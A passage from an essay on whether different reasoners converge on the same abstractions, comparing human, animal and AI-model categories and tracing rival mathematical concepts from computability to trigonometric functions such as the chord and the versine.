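Which abstractions are useful also depends on how long the reasoner lives. A creature that lived for a thousandth of a second or a million years might have no use for the temperature of a cup of tea. Gases are also an unusually favourable case for the hypothesis, because conservation laws determine which variables matter, and nobody has found a comparable law for concepts like "strategy" or "friendship".

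### Comparing people with animals and AI systems

Wentworth and Lorell agree that convergence is partly an empirical matter. They note that young children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. The brains of different species provide similar evidence. Erik and colleagues quote a survey of neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, which occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. But only some animals arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns, so the same function can occur with different layouts.

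AI systems allow more direct comparisons. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues published a study of how AI models judge 1,854 everyday objects. Each question named or showed three objects, and the model had to pick the odd one out. The researchers collected 4.7 million answers, covering less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible triples. An earlier project had collected about as many answers from people to the same kind of question.

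Du and colleagues used the answers to assign each object 66 numbers, chosen so that objects with similar numbers tended to stay together. The numbers grouped objects much as people do, into clusters such as animals, food and vehicles, and many of the 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning. The numbers also partly matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, are now several generations old.

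Also in 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared people's categories with groupings based on language models' internal representations of the same words, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The broad groups matched far better than chance, but the models captured little of people's sense of which members are typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the researchers' measure, the models also compressed more efficiently than people, who kept distinctions that a pure compressor would drop. We would expect this if people use their categories for more than saving memory.

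Both studies measure which things a reasoner treats as alike. They don't show that reasoners who group things alike do so in the same way, or that they would draw the same conclusions from the category. *Reality and Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the claim that AI models trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. It accepts that the convergence is real. But researchers measure it by working out how similar a model's representations of different items are to one another, then comparing that pattern across models. A shared pattern could come from the statistics of the data rather than from a deeper reality.

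Language models learn from what people write, and image models mostly from what people choose to photograph, so any match between their categories and human ones is weak evidence about what an independent reasoner would find. Systems trained on measurements that people hadn't sorted or labelled would provide a better test, though people would still have designed the instruments.

### Mathematical concepts

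Erik and colleagues note that the work on natural abstractions doesn't directly cover mathematical ones. Natural latents explain connections between uncertain quantities, but an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about the cosine of 60 degrees. A mathematical pattern can summarize physical things, as the Fibonacci numbers do for the spirals on a pine cone, but most of mathematics has no such role. The best evidence about mathematical concepts comes from history.

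Some evidence favours convergence. The Maya developed numerals in which a digit's position affects its value, and a sign for zero, with no contact with the Babylonians, Indians or Chinese. The choice of base did not converge, since the Maya counted mainly in twenties and the Babylonians in sixties. Mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, found the series for cosine by about 1500, and Isaac Newton found it again in the 1660s, independently as far as anyone knows. But the function itself did not arise independently, because Indian and European trigonometry both grew out of Greek astronomy.

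Definitions of computability provide a stronger case. In 1936 Alonzo Church defined a computable function using a notation for building functions out of other functions. Alan Turing defined it using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and Emil Post independently described a very similar device. Kurt Gödel had already proposed a definition based on systems of equations. Most of these definitions look very different, but they all turned out to describe the same functions of whole numbers. Some of these people knew one another's work, and all of them were trying to capture what a person can do by following rules. Even so, it wasn't obvious from the definitions that they would agree.

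The agreement doesn't extend to functions of real numbers, where two reasonable definitions of computation disagree about functions as familiar as cosine. In the first, which follows Turing, a machine receives better and better approximations to the input. It can calculate cosine to any accuracy, but it can't always tell whether a number is exactly zero, because a later digit might not be zero. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed the second in 1989. Their machine stores real numbers exactly and can add, multiply, divide and compare them in single steps. It can tell immediately whether a number is zero, but it can't compute cosine. Any calculation it finishes produces a ratio of two polynomials, and cosine doesn't match such a ratio on any interval.

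Calculus has rival versions too. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous by adding positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. This justifies something close to Newton's calculation for x². His small amount o becomes an infinitesimal, and dropping it means rounding 2x + o to the nearest real number. Robinson's approach, *nonstandard analysis*, is consistent with the usual one, and anything it proves about the ordinary real numbers is also a theorem of ZFC. Mathematicians trained in the two approaches would be like Alice and Bob, making the same predictions with different variables. Most mathematicians use limits, perhaps partly because limits were the only rigorous option for about a century.

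*Constructive* mathematicians do not accept some standard theorems, because they accept that something exists only if a proof provides a way to find it. Suppose a continuous function is below zero at 0 and above zero at 1. In ordinary calculus, it must equal zero somewhere in between. In the version Errett Bishop published in 1967, we can find a point where the function is as close to zero as we like, but not always one where it is exactly zero. Constructive mathematicians also can't assume that building the real numbers from cuts gives the same numbers as building them from sequences, because the usual proof relies on principles that some of them reject. A reasoner who cared only about what can be calculated might well prefer Bishop's concepts to ours.

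Even within trigonometry, the favoured functions have changed. Around the year 150, the astronomer Ptolemy compiled a table of *chords*, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. His circle had a radius of 60, and his table covered angles from half a degree to 180 degrees in half-degree steps. He had no cosine, but anyone can find one from his table:

cos θ = chord(180° − 2θ)/120

For the taut cable at 60 degrees to the ground, the chord of 60° is 60, so the cosine is 60/120, or one half. Half a chord is a side of a right-angled triangle, so by about the year 500 Indian astronomers were using half-chords, which became the modern sine.

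The *versine*, 1 − cos θ, lasted much longer. Nineteenth-century navigators used tables of half the versine, the *haversine*, to calculate distances at sea. They multiplied by adding logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The haversine suited this method because it is never negative, while cosine is negative for angles between 90 and 180 degrees. This advantage disappeared once calculators replaced the tables, and few people now learn either function.

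Over a half-turn, the chord, cosine and versine of an angle each determine the other two, so they carry the same information. The history of trigonometry therefore supports the hypothesis that different reasoners keep the same information. It counts against the stronger hypothesis that they name the same functions, because people with the same brains and the same geometry changed their choice when their tools changed. The choice still isn't final, since one of the functions that Regehr and colleagues' program selected, cos 2x − 1, is the versine of 2x with its sign reversed.
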